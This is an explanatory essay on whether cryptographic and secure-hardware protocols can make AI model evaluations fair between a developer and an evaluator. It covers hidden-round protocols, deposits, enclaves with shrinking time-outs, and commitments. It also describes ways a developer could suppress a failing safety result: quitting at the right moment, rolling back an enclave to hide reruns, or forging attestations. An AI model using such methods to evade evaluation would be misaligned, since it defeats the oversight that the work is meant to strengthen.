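*Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) studied machines that can crash on a network without time limits. It showed that some failure detectors, components that give hints about which machines have crashed, make fair exchange solvable but not consensus, while others do the reverse. Many researchers had believed that fair exchange was the harder problem. The result doesn't restore fairness for two rivals, but it means that a proof by way of consensus holds only under its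 own assumptions about networks and failures.

According to *Optimistic Fair Exchange* (Schunter, 2000), guaranteed fairness is inefficient, has a high probability of error, or needs a third party that everyone assumes to be correct.

### Which assumptions a remedy can drop

Anyone who claims to restore fairness must have dropped at least one premise of Cleve's theorem or accepted a weaker guarantee. The table lists four premises and what the parties must rely on if they drop each one.

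| Premise | Remedy that drops it | What the parties then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the participants may cheat | Bring in more participants, so that cheats are a minority | The newcomers don't side with the cheat |
| Nobody outside the protocol takes part | A third party steps in when a run fails | The third party is honest and reachable |
| The parties share no public record | The result stays encrypted until somebody publishes a release token | Nobody can erase the record or forge an entry |
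| The honest party has a fixed limit on its computing time | The honest party can force the result open with extra computing | The other side isn't vastly faster |

The third party doesn't have to do much. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* describes a judge whom honest signers never need to call and who can rule without keeping records.

A public record can also serve as the outside party, and it may already exist for other purposes. *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues) proposes using a blockchain or Google's public logs of website certificates. A cheat who publishes a token to read the result also makes the token available to the honest party. Proof-of-work blockchains, however, are secure only if honest participants control most of the network's computing power, which is another form of the honest-majority assumption.

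Choudhuri and colleagues note that the impossibility still holds when a trusted source gives both parties the same random string in advance, and even when each party has a secure processor of the kind that runs enclaves.

Financial penalties don't stop a cheat from quitting, but they make quitting expensive. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule them out, because it concerns only how far a quitter can move the result. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that the parties would need a precise estimate of what a cheat stands to gain, and that in many cases nobody can put a value on the output. This may be true when a developer is hiding a dangerous capability.

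The theorem also does not prevent the honest party from noticing that the other has quit. In the three-coin protocol, the evaluator sees at once that a key is missing. Convincing an outsider is harder, because an evaluator who disliked the outcome could discard a valid key and claim it never arrived.

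## Weaker guarantees that two parties can reach alone

Cleve's theorem rules out a method that computes every function fairly between two parties, but some individual functions can be computed fairly. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that one of these is the comparison of two secret numbers, which seems very similar to checking a score against a limit. Until then, cryptographers had assumed for two decades that all the exceptions were trivial.

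### Comparing a score with a limit

Suppose a developer has privately counted how many of 400 prompts its model answers harmfully, and an evaluator has a secret limit. They want to learn only whether the count is above the limit.

The protocol starts with a joint computation that computes the answer and gives each party a set of random-looking shares. This step needs only security with abort, because the shares reveal nothing until the parties combine them. The parties then exchange shares in 401 iterations, one for each possible count from 0 to 400. A party whose count is 70 gets the answer in iteration 70 and a blank in all the others. If the developer stops responding in iteration k before the evaluator has its answer, the evaluator assumes that the developer's count was k and does the comparison itself.

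Say the limit is 72:

- If the count is 90, the evaluator gets the answer in iteration 72 and the developer in iteration 90. By the time the developer sees the bad news, the evaluator already has it.
- If the count is 60, the developer gets the answer in iteration 60 and might quit in iteration 65. The evaluator then compares 65 with 72 and still concludes, correctly, that the count is not above the limit.
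- If a developer with a count of 90 quits in iteration 50, the evaluator wrongly concludes that the count is within the limit. But the developer has seen only blanks, and it could have caused the same error by entering 50 in the first place.

The same rule with the roles reversed protects the developer from an evaluator who quits. The drawback is that the number of iterations grows with the range of possible numbers.

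Unfortunately, in an enclave evaluation neither party holds the score beforehand. It depends on the developer's model and the evaluator's questions together, so the function to compute is "does this model pass this test?" Here is a tiny version with three models and two tests:

| | Chemistry questions | Hacking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model weak on chemistry | Fail | Pass |
| Model weak on hacking | Pass | Fail |
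| Model that refuses everything | Pass | Pass |

The first two rows form an XOR, which Cleve's theorem shows two parties cannot compute fairly. The comparison protocol works only for functions that contain no XOR. Gordon and colleagues found a second protocol that works for some functions that do contain one.

In *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, Asharov, Beimel and colleagues later determined exactly which yes/no functions with a fixed, finite table have a fair protocol. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a fair protocol exists if and only if some weighted sum of the rows, or of the columns, gives all ones or all zeros, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. With only the first two rows, weights of a and 1 − a give (1 − a, a), which can't be (1, 1) or (0, 0). The third row is already all ones, so the full table has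 a fair protocol.

So the question "is the score below the limit?" qualifies in theory, if the developer could enter a model that always passes. In a test for harmful answers, a model that refuses everything would do so.

This has limited use here. The definition of fairness lets the developer enter any model, so quitting counts as entering a different one. In the protocol of Asharov and colleagues, an evaluator whose partner quits early usually ends up with the verdict on a randomly chosen model, which is the GPT-2 problem again. If the parties fix the model in advance by publishing its hash, the always-refusing model is no longer a valid entry, and the argument that relied on it no longer applies. Nobody could write out the table for real models either, because its rows would have to cover every possible setting of billions of weights.

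The exact line between two-party functions that can be computed fairly and those that can't is known only for yes/no functions that give both parties the same answer. For yes/no functions that give the parties different answers, Asharov and colleagues left a gap between the functions they could prove fair and those they could prove unfair. Dachman-Soled, in *Revisiting Fairness in MPC*, still calls the two-party case well understood.

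Even if a fair pass/fail protocol were practical, it would discard most of the result. A model that gives 72 harmful answers and one that gives 4 would both get "pass". The evaluator couldn't see whether the failures were concentrated in chemistry or hacking, and couldn't pool counts from several runs for a more precise estimate.

### Hiding the round that matters

If complete fairness is out of reach, the parties can settle for a protocol that is fair most of the time. Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, made this precise. They kept the ideal world in which a trusted party always gives both sides the result, but allowed the real protocol to differ from it noticeably. A protocol is 1/p-secure if, for every efficient adversary in the real protocol, there is one in the fair ideal world such that no efficient program D can tell the two worlds apart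 by more than

|Pr[D(REAL) = 1] − Pr[D(IDEAL) = 1]| ≤ 1/p + a negligible amount

With p = 10, cheating can make at most a 10% difference to what happens.

Their protocol for results with few possible values works like this:

1. A joint computation picks a secret round i* at random from 1 to r.
2. It prepares a list of r values for each party. Those before round i* are dummies, which don't depend on the other party's secret. From round i* onwards every value is the real result.
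3. It splits each value into two shares and gives one share to each party.
4. In each round, the evaluator sends the share that completes the developer's value, and then the developer sends the share that completes the evaluator's.
5. If one party stops, the other keeps the last value it completed.

The developer gets its value first in each round, so it can cheat only by stopping in round i*, which nothing marks when it arrives. If it stops earlier, it has seen only dummies, and if it stops later, the evaluator already has the real result.

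How well this works depends on how often a dummy looks like the real result. If each dummy matches it with probability at least α, Gordon and Katz prove that the developer stops in round i* with probability at most 1/(αr). To keep α from being too small, the joint computation makes one dummy in p completely random. The rest come from running the developer's model on randomly chosen questions. If there are |Z| possible results, then α is at least 1/(p|Z|), and setting

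r = p² × |Z|

brings the developer's chance down to 1/p. At 20 rounds per second, which is plausible over a long-distance connection, the protocol would take:

| Output | p = 10 | p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (2 possible results) | 200 rounds, 10 seconds | 2 million rounds, 28 hours |
| Count from 0 to 400 (401 possible results) | 40,100 rounds, 33 minutes | 401 million rounds, 232 days |

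To see the gamble in action, take p = 10 and a pass/fail result. Suppose the developer's model passes on almost any questions but will fail on these. One dummy in ten is random and half of those are fails, so about one dummy in 20 is a fail. The developer's plan is to stop at the first fail it sees. It stops in exactly the right round with probability

(1/200) × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁹⁹) ≈ 0.10

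In the other nine runs out of ten, the developer stops at a dummy, and the evaluator is left with a dummy too.

Those odds are poor for a developer who wants to learn the result and keep it from the evaluator. But a developer who only wants there to be no result can stop in round 1, which neither partial nor complete fairness prevents.

It can also leave the honest party with a dummy value after an early stop. The evaluator's dummies are the results of running a random model on its questions. In the formal protocol, the random model is a random string of weights, which would produce gibberish and presumably pass a test for harmful answers. Beimel and colleagues, who extended the idea to larger groups, point out that in their version for small ranges, an early stop can leave honest parties with a value inconsistent with their own inputs. An evaluator should therefore record "stopped in round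 57" rather than publish the last value it received.

The number of rounds the method needs grows with the number of possible results, so it would be unworkable for the full text of 400 answers. Gordon and Katz also describe a function with huge inputs and outputs for which no protocol is 1/p-secure for any p noticeably above 2.

The hidden round comes from work on coin tossing by Moran, Naor and Segev. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, they gave each party random bits until a secret round and the same final bit from then on. Suppose the developer wants a 1 and quits as soon as it sees a 0. It quits in the secret round with probability about 1/r, and the evaluator then outputs a random bit instead of 0. Half of those random bits are 1s, so the developer's advantage is about 1/(2r), or half a percentage point when r is 100.

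A refined version reduces the bias to at most 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant. Cleve's lower bound is 1/(8r + 2), so the protocol is within about a factor of two of the best possible. This is good enough for two rivals who want to choose test questions at random from a larger pool. *On the Black Box Complexity of Optimally Fair Coin Tossing* notes that the only known protocol with a bias this low relies on oblivious transfer, which lets a recipient choose one of two messages without the sender finding out which. Known protocols that use only the simplest cryptographic assumptions have a bias on the order of 1/√r.

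### Releasing the result a little at a time

Gradual release, the method behind the 1985 contract-signing protocol of Even, Goldreich and Lempel, is meant to keep both parties equally close to learning the result throughout the exchange. Suppose the enclave encrypts the result under a 128-bit key and gives each party the information needed to reveal the key to the other party bit by bit. If the developer quits, the evaluator can find the missing bits by trying every possibility.

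But the developer probably has far more computers than the evaluator. Suppose the developer quits when the evaluator has 60 bits left to find and the developer has 59. An evaluator with one processor that tests 10 billion keys per second would need up to 3.7 years, while a developer with 100,000 of these processors would need less than ten minutes.

*Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) accommodates this by letting the protocol depend on how long the adversary can compute. But the evaluator would have to know that time in advance, and an honest evaluator still has to search for any missing bits. Gordon and Katz add that the protocol doesn't specify when an honest party should attempt this search. If the developer knows how much searching the evaluator is willing to do, it can quit just before the search becomes short enough to attempt.

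Releasing the score itself bit by bit is worse, because the developer already has a good idea of what it will be. A count from 0 to 400 takes nine bits. If the developer expects between 60 and 100 harmful answers, it can work out the exact count from the six lowest bits. It learns nothing new from the last three bits, but the evaluator might still need them.

The parties could instead release the results prompt by prompt, so that both see the running score. This has one real advantage, which is that a run that stops halfway still leaves the evaluator with something. But a score is an average, and averages are easy to predict from a sample. If the prompts come in random order and the model gives harmful answers at a rate of s, the typical error in predicting the final score from the first n prompts is

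√(s(1 − s) × (1/n − 1/400))

For the model with a true rate of 20%, that gives:

| Prompts released | Typical error in predicting the final score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 percentage points |
| 100 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 2.0 points |
| 300 | 1.2 points |

An estimate with an error of 5.3 points is often accurate enough for deciding whether to quit. Suppose 15 of the first 50 answers are harmful and the limit is 18%, or 72 answers out of 400. A run that ended exactly at the limit would have at least 15 harmful answers in its first 50 only about 2% of the time. The developer can therefore be fairly sure the run will fail after only an eighth of the test.

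The evaluator sees the same 15 answers, so in a narrow sense the release is fair. But the developer needs only a hunch to decide whether to quit, while the evaluator needs a result that it can publish and defend. A result of 15 harmful answers out of 50 would be much easier to dispute than one from all 400 planned prompts.

Prompt-by-prompt release also brings back the problem of discarded runs. Suppose the 20% model's developer quits whenever more than nine of the first 50 answers are harmful, and the rules let it start again. About one in four of its completed runs then pass, instead of about one in six. Each discarded run uses only 50 prompts' worth of computing. If all the prompts stayed sealed until the end, the developer could base the decision to quit only on its own earlier tests.

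### Deposits that a quitter loses

The parties can make quitting expensive instead of trying to make it useless. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014), Bentov and Kumaresan built this from a payment they call claim-or-refund. One party locks up some money. The other can claim it by publishing a particular secret before a deadline, and otherwise the first party gets it back. Bitcoin can enforce this with two transactions, and Bentov and Kumaresan note that a trusted bank would also work.

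With two of these payments, the parties can share an evaluation result. The enclave can encrypt the result and give each party half of the key, so that both halves are needed to read it. It also publishes a hash of each half so that anyone can check whether a half is genuine.

1. The evaluator locks up a deposit, which the developer can claim by publishing both halves by Friday.
2. The developer locks up an equal deposit, which the evaluator can claim by publishing its own half by Wednesday.
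3. The evaluator publishes its half and takes the developer's deposit. The developer now has both halves and can read the result.
4. The developer publishes its half and takes the evaluator's deposit. Now both have the result, and neither has gained or lost any money.

If the developer reads the result and goes silent, the evaluator keeps the developer's deposit and gets its own back on Friday. If the evaluator never publishes its half, both parties get their money back and neither learns the result.

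Bentov and Kumaresan point out that with the older methods the honest party has to do extra work to restore fairness, while the cheat "essentially gets away with cheating". With a penalty, the cheat pays the honest party, but that party still doesn't get the result. The penalty also applies only to someone who quits after learning the output, so a developer who stops the run halfway through because the timing looks bad loses nothing. The parties could extend the penalty to cover this only if they could establish who had stopped the run.

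Deposits also cost participants money even when everyone follows the protocol. In *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness*, Friolo, Massacci and colleagues (2022) simulated several of these protocols using Bloomberg trading data and found that locking up money for a long run could cost a participant up to 0.49% of its value. They concluded that some of the designs, including Bentov and Kumaresan's original for larger groups, were practical only for participants with a lot of capital. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan later made that design more efficient.

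In the four steps above, the evaluator has to lock up as much as the developer, because the developer gets its money back from the evaluator's deposit. A nonprofit evaluator couldn't match a deposit large enough to worry a leading AI company. A program on a blockchain could remove the need for a matching deposit by letting the developer reclaim its own deposit when it publishes its half.

To deter a developer from stopping, the deposit would have to be at least 68% of the cost of a fail, by the earlier calculation, if the developer has a 16% chance of passing and a pass is worth as much to it as a fail costs. If a fail would cost $1 billion, the deposit would be $680 million, and locking it up might cost $3.3 million at the rate of 0.49%. If the penalty covered every unexplained stop and there were a 1% chance of an innocent crash, an honest developer would expect to lose another $6.8 million.

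### Players who respond to incentives

Penalties rely on the parties weighing costs and benefits, but Cleve's theorem also covers a cheat who may deviate from the protocol in any way, even at a loss. Some cryptographers have therefore asked whether fairness is possible between parties who pursue only their own interests. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

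*Toward a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, by Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, gave a discouraging first answer for two parties who can stop early. In one of its cases, which Groce and Katz describe in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, the parties compute an XOR. Each party gains 1 if only it gets the right answer, loses 1 if only the other does, and otherwise gets 0. No fair protocol for this case gives the right answer more than half the time.

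Groce and Katz noticed that these parties had no reason to take part. If both get the right answer, each scores 0. If they skip the protocol and both guess, each is the only one right a quarter of the time and the only one wrong a quarter of the time, so each again averages 0. If each instead scores ½ when both are right, taking part is worth ½ and guessing is worth ⅛, and a fair protocol exists.

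More generally, if both parties would be strictly worse off by quitting or lying when a trusted referee does the computing, then a protocol without the referee exists in which following the rules is a Nash equilibrium. It again uses a hidden round, and the dummy values are the guesses each party would make if the other quit.

By the same theorem, no protocol can make a party stay if it would rather quit even with a perfect referee. Groce and Katz also assume that every party would rather know the right answer than not. A developer that already knows its model can help design a bioweapon, and wants nobody else to find out, would rather quit even with a perfect referee and does not meet Groce and Katz's assumption.

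The main objection to using deposits between states or leading laboratories is that hiding a result may be worth more to them than the deposit. A government may be unwilling to reveal a military capability at any price, and it can pay almost any deposit out of taxes. A laboratory might expect a bad result to end its lead over its rivals, and that lead could be worth more than any deposit it would agree to. Raising the deposit eventually drives away honest parties, who worry about losing it in a crash, before it is high enough to deter dishonest ones.

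Part of the reply is that the deposit only has to cover the difference between how much a fail would hurt and how much an unexplained stop would hurt, not the full value of the secret. If customers or treaty partners would treat a stop almost as badly as a fail, a modest deposit is enough. A company that needs a pass before it can sell its model also wants the test to finish, at least if it has a reasonable chance of passing, so it comes much closer to meeting the conditions of Groce and Katz's theorem.

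Hidden rounds can also reduce the deposit needed to deter cheating. If learning the result while denying it to the evaluator would be worth G to the developer, but an attempt has only a one-in-ten chance of success under the protocol, a deposit of a little over G/10 makes the attempt unprofitable. For a $500 million advantage, that is about $50 million.

These replies work for a commercial developer who is unsure of its result. They don't work for a developer who is certain to fail and gains from having no result, because hiding the round doesn't reduce that gain. A deposit also can't bind a party that refuses to pay it, and a state that would give up any sum to hide a capability can refuse before the evaluation begins.

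## Whether secure hardware restores fairness

An enclave resembles a trusted third party, except that its host can switch it off or block its messages. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) shows that the fairness an enclave can provide depends on how many of the parties have one and whether the enclaves have a trusted clock, meaning one that the host can't adjust.

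### Why an enclave needs a clock

Without clocks, fairness remains impossible for computations in general, even if both parties have enclaves. Pass and colleagues note that Cleve's theorem still applies, and it is easy to see how his attack carries over. Suppose two enclaves toss a coin over several rounds. Each must be able to give its owner a backup value if the other side goes silent. But an enclave without a clock can't tell real silence from a host that is holding back messages, so a cheating developer can do the following:

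1. Collect the next outgoing message from its enclave without sending it.
2. Tell the enclave that the evaluator has stopped responding.
3. Read the backup value that the enclave releases.
4. Send the message if it likes that value, throw the message away if it doesn't, and quit.

With a trusted clock, the enclave can keep the backup value to itself until it is too late for the message to count.

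### What one enclave can do

One enclave with a clock is enough for a fair coin toss. Suppose the developer hosts it. In rounds 1 and 2, the enclave and the evaluator set up an encrypted channel. In round 3, the enclave tosses a coin and sends the result to the evaluator through the developer's machine. If nothing arrives by the end of that round, the evaluator tosses its own coin. The enclave shows its result to the developer only in round 4.

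The developer can block the message, but must decide whether to do so without knowing the coin's value. An easy set of questions therefore comes up half the time whatever the developer does, compared with up to 69% of the time in Cleve's three-coin protocol. The formal proof also relies on a public reference string, which a trusted body such as the chip's manufacturer would have to generate.

One enclave isn't enough to make every computation fair. Pass and colleagues prove this for contract signing by formalizing the last-message argument. They repeatedly delete the final message until none are left. Fairness justifies each deletion, because if a party who quits before the last message can still get a signature, the other party must be able to get one too.

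This argument also holds under a looser definition of fairness, which lets the honest party finish later than the quitter. It would fail if each deletion could double the waiting time, because 100 deletions would multiply it by about 10³⁰. But an evaluator without an enclave runs its side of the protocol on an ordinary computer, so it can set the clock forward and finish at once. Every second deletion therefore resets the waiting time, and the delays never build up.

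### Two enclaves and a shrinking time-out

If both parties have enclaves with trusted clocks, they can compute any function with this looser kind of fairness. Pass and colleagues' protocol works like this:

1. Each party loads its secret into its own enclave.
2. The enclaves agree on an encryption key and exchange the secrets. Both can now compute the result, but neither shows it to its owner.
3. Each enclave sets a time for releasing the result, initially 2^λ rounds away, where λ is a number that the parties choose to make the wait absurdly long.
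4. The enclaves send each other encrypted acknowledgements. Whenever an enclave receives one, it halves its own time-out.
5. After λ turns, the time-outs have run down and both owners get the result.

For example, if λ = 40 and the time-out is counted in seconds, the enclaves are initially set to release the result after about 34,800 years. At 20 turns per second, they take about two seconds to reduce that delay to one second.

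Suppose the developer lets its enclave receive the evaluator's 30th acknowledgement but stops its own enclave's 30th acknowledgement from getting out. The developer's enclave then has a time-out of 2¹⁰ seconds, or 17 minutes. The evaluator's enclave has received only 29 acknowledgements, so its time-out is 34 minutes. After that, the evaluator's enclave releases the result without needing anything more from the developer.

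| Last acknowledgement that reaches the quitter's enclave | Quitter gets the result after | Other party gets it after |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 34 years | 68 years |
| 20th | 12 days | 24 days |
| 25th | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| 30th | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 35th | 32 seconds | 64 seconds |

If the quitter learns the result by time t, the honest party learns it by 2t. Pass and colleagues call this Δ-fairness, where Δ(t) is the honest party's deadline, here 2t. Δ-fairness removes the main weakness of releasing a key bit by bit, because a developer with 100,000 processors can't make its enclave's clock run faster.

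Following step 2 literally in an evaluation would put a copy of the developer's weights on the evaluator's hardware, which would have to be big enough to run them. The parties could avoid this by running the test in the developer's enclave, which would send the encrypted result to the evaluator's enclave before the countdown starts. If the developer blocked that message, the countdown would not start and neither side would learn the result. However, running the test there would require the evaluator's questions to go into the developer's machine.

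A developer who only wants to prevent a result can still quit at the start and leave the evaluator waiting 34,800 years. In *Hidden ∆-fairness*, Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (2024) point out that a party who aborts before the other has properly started can prevent the other party from ever getting an output. They think this limitation is inherent in the setting.

### The quitter's head start

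Choudhuri and colleagues object that the cheating party controls the delay. The honest party may have to wait twice as long, and the cheating party can choose a point at which that means minutes or hours. With a nine-hour lead, a developer could launch its model in the morning, before the evaluator sees the failing score that evening. A treaty inspector might not mind a nine-hour delay, but a developer who quits after the 15th acknowledgement delays the result by more than two years.

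The factor of two is easy to reduce, because the argument doesn't require the enclaves to halve the time-out. If each acknowledgement cut it by 1%, the countdown would take about 2,760 turns, or a little over two minutes, and the honest party would wait only about 1% longer than the quitter. The 12-day lead would shrink to about three hours, but the quitter would still decide how long both sides wait.

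Bayreuther and colleagues give the example of two traders who compare secret predictions, where one times its exit so that it gets the answer before the stock market closes and the other gets it afterwards. In their protocol, the enclaves randomly choose the starting time-out and the rate at which it shrinks, and keep both secret, so a cheating trader doesn't know when to quit. The enclaves also toss a secret coin to decide which of them gets a shorter time-out, so a trader who quits has only a 50% chance of seeing the result first.

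The drawback is a longer delay when the cheat is lucky. If each acknowledgement divides the time-out by four, the honest party can wait 16 times as long as the cheat. Processing an acknowledgement took 0.3 milliseconds on the test machine, so network delay would account for most of the running time.

### Clocks that the host can shift

Pass and colleagues wrote that real processors such as Intel's SGX, an earlier enclave design, offer a trusted clock. However, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) treats both the processor's time counter and remote time servers as untrusted. On the first version of SGX, the operating system handles readings of the counter and can change them. The later version lets the enclave read the counter directly, but a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can still interfere.

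A host can also mislead an enclave that gets the time from a server. *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that common time protocols assume a request and its reply take equally long to travel. If the host delays the request by ten minutes and the software accepts the late reply, the enclave's clock ends up five minutes fast. An enclave counting down to a release would then give the host its result five minutes early.

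Bayreuther and colleagues suggest digitally signed time stamps from an outside server. If the enclave uses the stamped time without adding an allowance for transit, delays can only make its clock slow, which postpones the result for the host who caused them. But the parties then have to trust the server not to sign a future time, which brings back a third party, though in a very small role.

### Restarting from an older copy

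An honest party's enclave also has to keep running until its time-out expires. If a power cut on day 20 of a 24-day wait wipes its memory, the result is lost. Evaluations that run for days have the same problem, so an enclave may encrypt its progress and save it to the host's disk. The host can't read the saved file, but it can keep old copies and supply one after a restart, which is called a rollback attack. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), the restarting program cannot tell a rollback attack from a harmless crash, and an attacker can repeat the attack to get unlimited guesses at a password that is supposed to lock after a few attempts.

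In an evaluation, rollback can hide reruns. Suppose the enclave allows one run on 400 questions that it draws at random from a pool. The developer hosts the enclave and sees the result first. If the model fails, the developer blocks the evaluator's copy of the result, cuts the power, restores the saved file from before the run and starts again. The restored file contains no record of an earlier run, and every attestation is genuine. Twenty hidden runs would give the model with a true rate of 20% a 97% chance of passing at least once. Fixing the questions and every source of randomness beforehand would prevent this, because each rerun would then produce the same score.

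An evaluator who hosts the enclave could use rollback to get around a limit on the number of questions and learn more about the model than the developer agreed to. The ideal enclave in Pass and colleagues' proofs can't be rolled back. Martinico and Kohlweiss, in *AGATE*, doubt that any real enclave fully matches this ideal, and they cite a protocol that is secure with the ideal enclave but can leak secrets after a rollback.

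The simplest defence is to save nothing that survives a restart. The enclaves that Trask and colleagues describe keep their disk keys only in protected memory, so a restarted enclave can't read its old files. It also has a new key pair, so both parties have to upload their secrets again and both learn about the restart. But a crash on the sixth day of a week-long test then destroys all the work done so far.

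An enclave that has to save its progress can detect rollback with a counter that only goes up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how the enclave increases the counter and stores the new value in the saved file as a version number. If the counter is at 8 and the host supplies file 7, the enclave stops. An honest host can fail the same check if the power goes out after the counter reaches 8 but before the enclave finishes saving file 8. A strict enclave would then lock itself, and the evaluator would have to work out whether this was an accident or an attempted rollback.

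*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) reports that commercial enclaves rarely offer such counters. It also distinguishes rollback from cloning, in which the host runs several copies of an enclave at once. *Chimera* (2026) finds that enclaves still don't guarantee that a program resumes where it left off.

An outside record can replace the counter. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* describes designs that use a public ledger to check whether a saved state is current. Before releasing a result, the enclave would post its version number to the ledger. After a restart, it would send the ledger a fresh random number and accept only a signed reply containing both the random number and the latest version number. The host could still block the reply, but then the enclave would not start. The host could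 therefore stop the evaluation but not secretly repeat it.

### Who should host

The two-enclave protocol is one of four ways to divide control of the hardware. The first three rows below cover arrangements with a single enclave, where the host also holds the rental account.

| Layout | What the developer can stop | What the evaluator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts | The run at any time, and the evaluator's copy of the result | The run before it starts, by withholding its questions or approval |
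| Evaluator hosts | The run before it starts, by withholding its weights or approval | The run at any time, and the developer's copy of the result |
| Neutral host | The run before it starts | The run before it starts |
| One enclave each | Any result, by quitting before or early in the countdown; later it can only delay the evaluator's copy | The same, with the roles reversed |

In every layout, a party's own code might also crash the run from inside.

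If the developer hosts the enclave, the weights stay on its own hardware, but the party with the strongest motive to suppress a fail has the most control over the run. Evaluator hosting removes most of that control, which makes it attractive for compulsory inspections. But the weights then sit on the evaluator's hardware, protected only by the enclave, and an evaluator with a grudge can keep stopping the run.

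A neutral host can stop the evaluation and withhold every copy of the result, so the parties have to trust it to deliver. They don't have to show it their secrets, so a neutral host is easier to find than a fully trusted third party. Neutral hosting is probably the best single-enclave layout for ordinary commercial evaluations.

The parties also need to know that the machine is where the neutral host claims it is. An attestation identifies the software and the chip, but doesn't by itself show who controls the building that houses the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to provide assurance about which data centre a protected machine is running in.

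If each party has an enclave, nobody can suppress the result once the countdown is well under way, but this requires extra hardware and dependable clocks. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) uses a shared public ledger so that only one of the two parties needs an enclave.

### When the attestation is false

All these layouts assume that attestations are genuine, and recent attacks have undermined that assumption on some current hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, lists two 2026 papers, *TEE.fail* and *Battering RAM*, on attacks that insert a device between the processor and its memory. The attackers need physical access to the machine, but the *Battering RAM* device is low-cost, according to the paper's title. *WireTap* (2025) used a similar approach against Intel's server version of SGX.

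*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's Milan server chips that extracts, without physical access, the secret seed behind the key that signs attestations. As the title suggests, a chip that can prove its firmware is up to date may still be insecure.

The software that connects attestation to the network can also fail. Sardar (2026) reports a high-severity vulnerability in every implementation of one method of attesting an enclave while setting up an encrypted connection. An extensive audit by Trail of Bits, a security company, had missed the vulnerability.

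Someone who extracts an attestation key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. In the two-enclave protocol, a developer with such a key could run an ordinary program in place of its enclave, receive the evaluator's questions in step 2, compute the result at once and quit. The evaluator's real enclave would hold its copy of the result for 34,800 years. A broken chip therefore removes fairness completely and exposes the evaluator's secrets.

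Choudhuri and colleagues' design limits this damage by using secure hardware only to release the result, while cryptography protects the computation itself. If the hardware fails, the parties lose fairness but keep their secrets and can still rely on the answer. But running a large model entirely under cryptography would require an enormous amount of extra computing.

These attacks affect particular products, and manufacturers may fix some of them in later chips. If two companies rent a machine from a neutral cloud provider, a physical attack would usually require help from the provider's staff. A state that hosts its own inspection has sole access to the machine, skilled engineers and plenty of time. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted whether chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and their doubts now look well founded.

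Two states could respond by guarding the machine together, from its purchase until the end of the test, so that neither is alone with it. But the guarantee would then depend on guards and seals as well as on the chip's signature. Without such precautions, attestation also becomes weaker evidence in a dispute. A state could forge the record of a clean run, or dismiss a genuine record of a bad run by claiming that the other side had forged it.

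## Commitments and tamper-evident logs made before results exist

A developer and an evaluator have less to dispute after a failed run if they recorded the terms before it began. An ordinary contract can state the number of questions and the pass limit, but not the weights or the questions themselves, which have to stay secret. The parties can instead publish a commitment to each secret, a value that fixes it without revealing it.

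### Fixing a secret without showing it

Suppose the evaluator wants to commit to a list of questions, m. It picks a random 256-bit number r and publishes

C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. To open the commitment later, the evaluator reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it equals C.

A commitment should be hiding, meaning that C reveals nothing useful about m. If m is easy to guess, this requires the random number r. If the evaluator committed to a secret limit between 0 and 400 harmful answers by publishing a hash of the limit alone, the developer could hash all 401 possibilities in a fraction of a second and find the match. With r included in the hash, the developer would also have to guess 256 random bits.

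A commitment should also be binding, meaning that the evaluator can't later open C as a different list. That would take a second pair, r′ and m′, with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding against someone with unlimited computing power. If C reveals nothing about m, every other list must also have some r′ that produces C, and an evaluator with unlimited computing power could find it.

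In an enclave evaluation, the parties can open their commitments inside the enclave instead of in public. Each party uploads its secret and r, and the enclave recomputes the hashes and runs the evaluation only if they match the published values. Attestation shows that the enclave's software includes this check.

A commitment ties the developer to one file but doesn't show that the file is the model the developer sells, so somebody still has to compare the two. The developer could also commit to ten models and later mention only the best without breaking any commitment. The developer should therefore record its commitments where other people can count them.

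### The terms to record

| Term | What the parties record | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commitment to the weights, the code that runs them and the settings | The developer swaps in a tamer model |
| Prompts | A commitment to the questions, and to the random seed if the enclave draws them from a pool | The evaluator adds harder questions, or a rerun draws an easier set |
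| Grading code | A hash of the program, or a written rubric | Either side reinterprets borderline answers |
| Sample size | A number, such as 400 | Somebody ends the test at a favourable moment |
| Pass limit | A number, such as 18% | The limit moves to suit the score |
| Permitted reruns | A maximum, and which failures qualify | A party discards results until it gets one it likes |
| Release rule | Who gets the result, in what order and in how much detail | The first recipient declares the result private |
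| Deadline | A date by which a result or a failure notice must be on record | The run stays "in progress" for ever |

Grading is the hardest of these to fix in advance. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff judged the outputs, and human judgement can't be hashed. The parties could agree on a written rubric and hide the running total from the graders, but two honest graders might still disagree about an answer.

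All this takes time to negotiate. Trask and colleagues already consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing power for double-blind evaluations.

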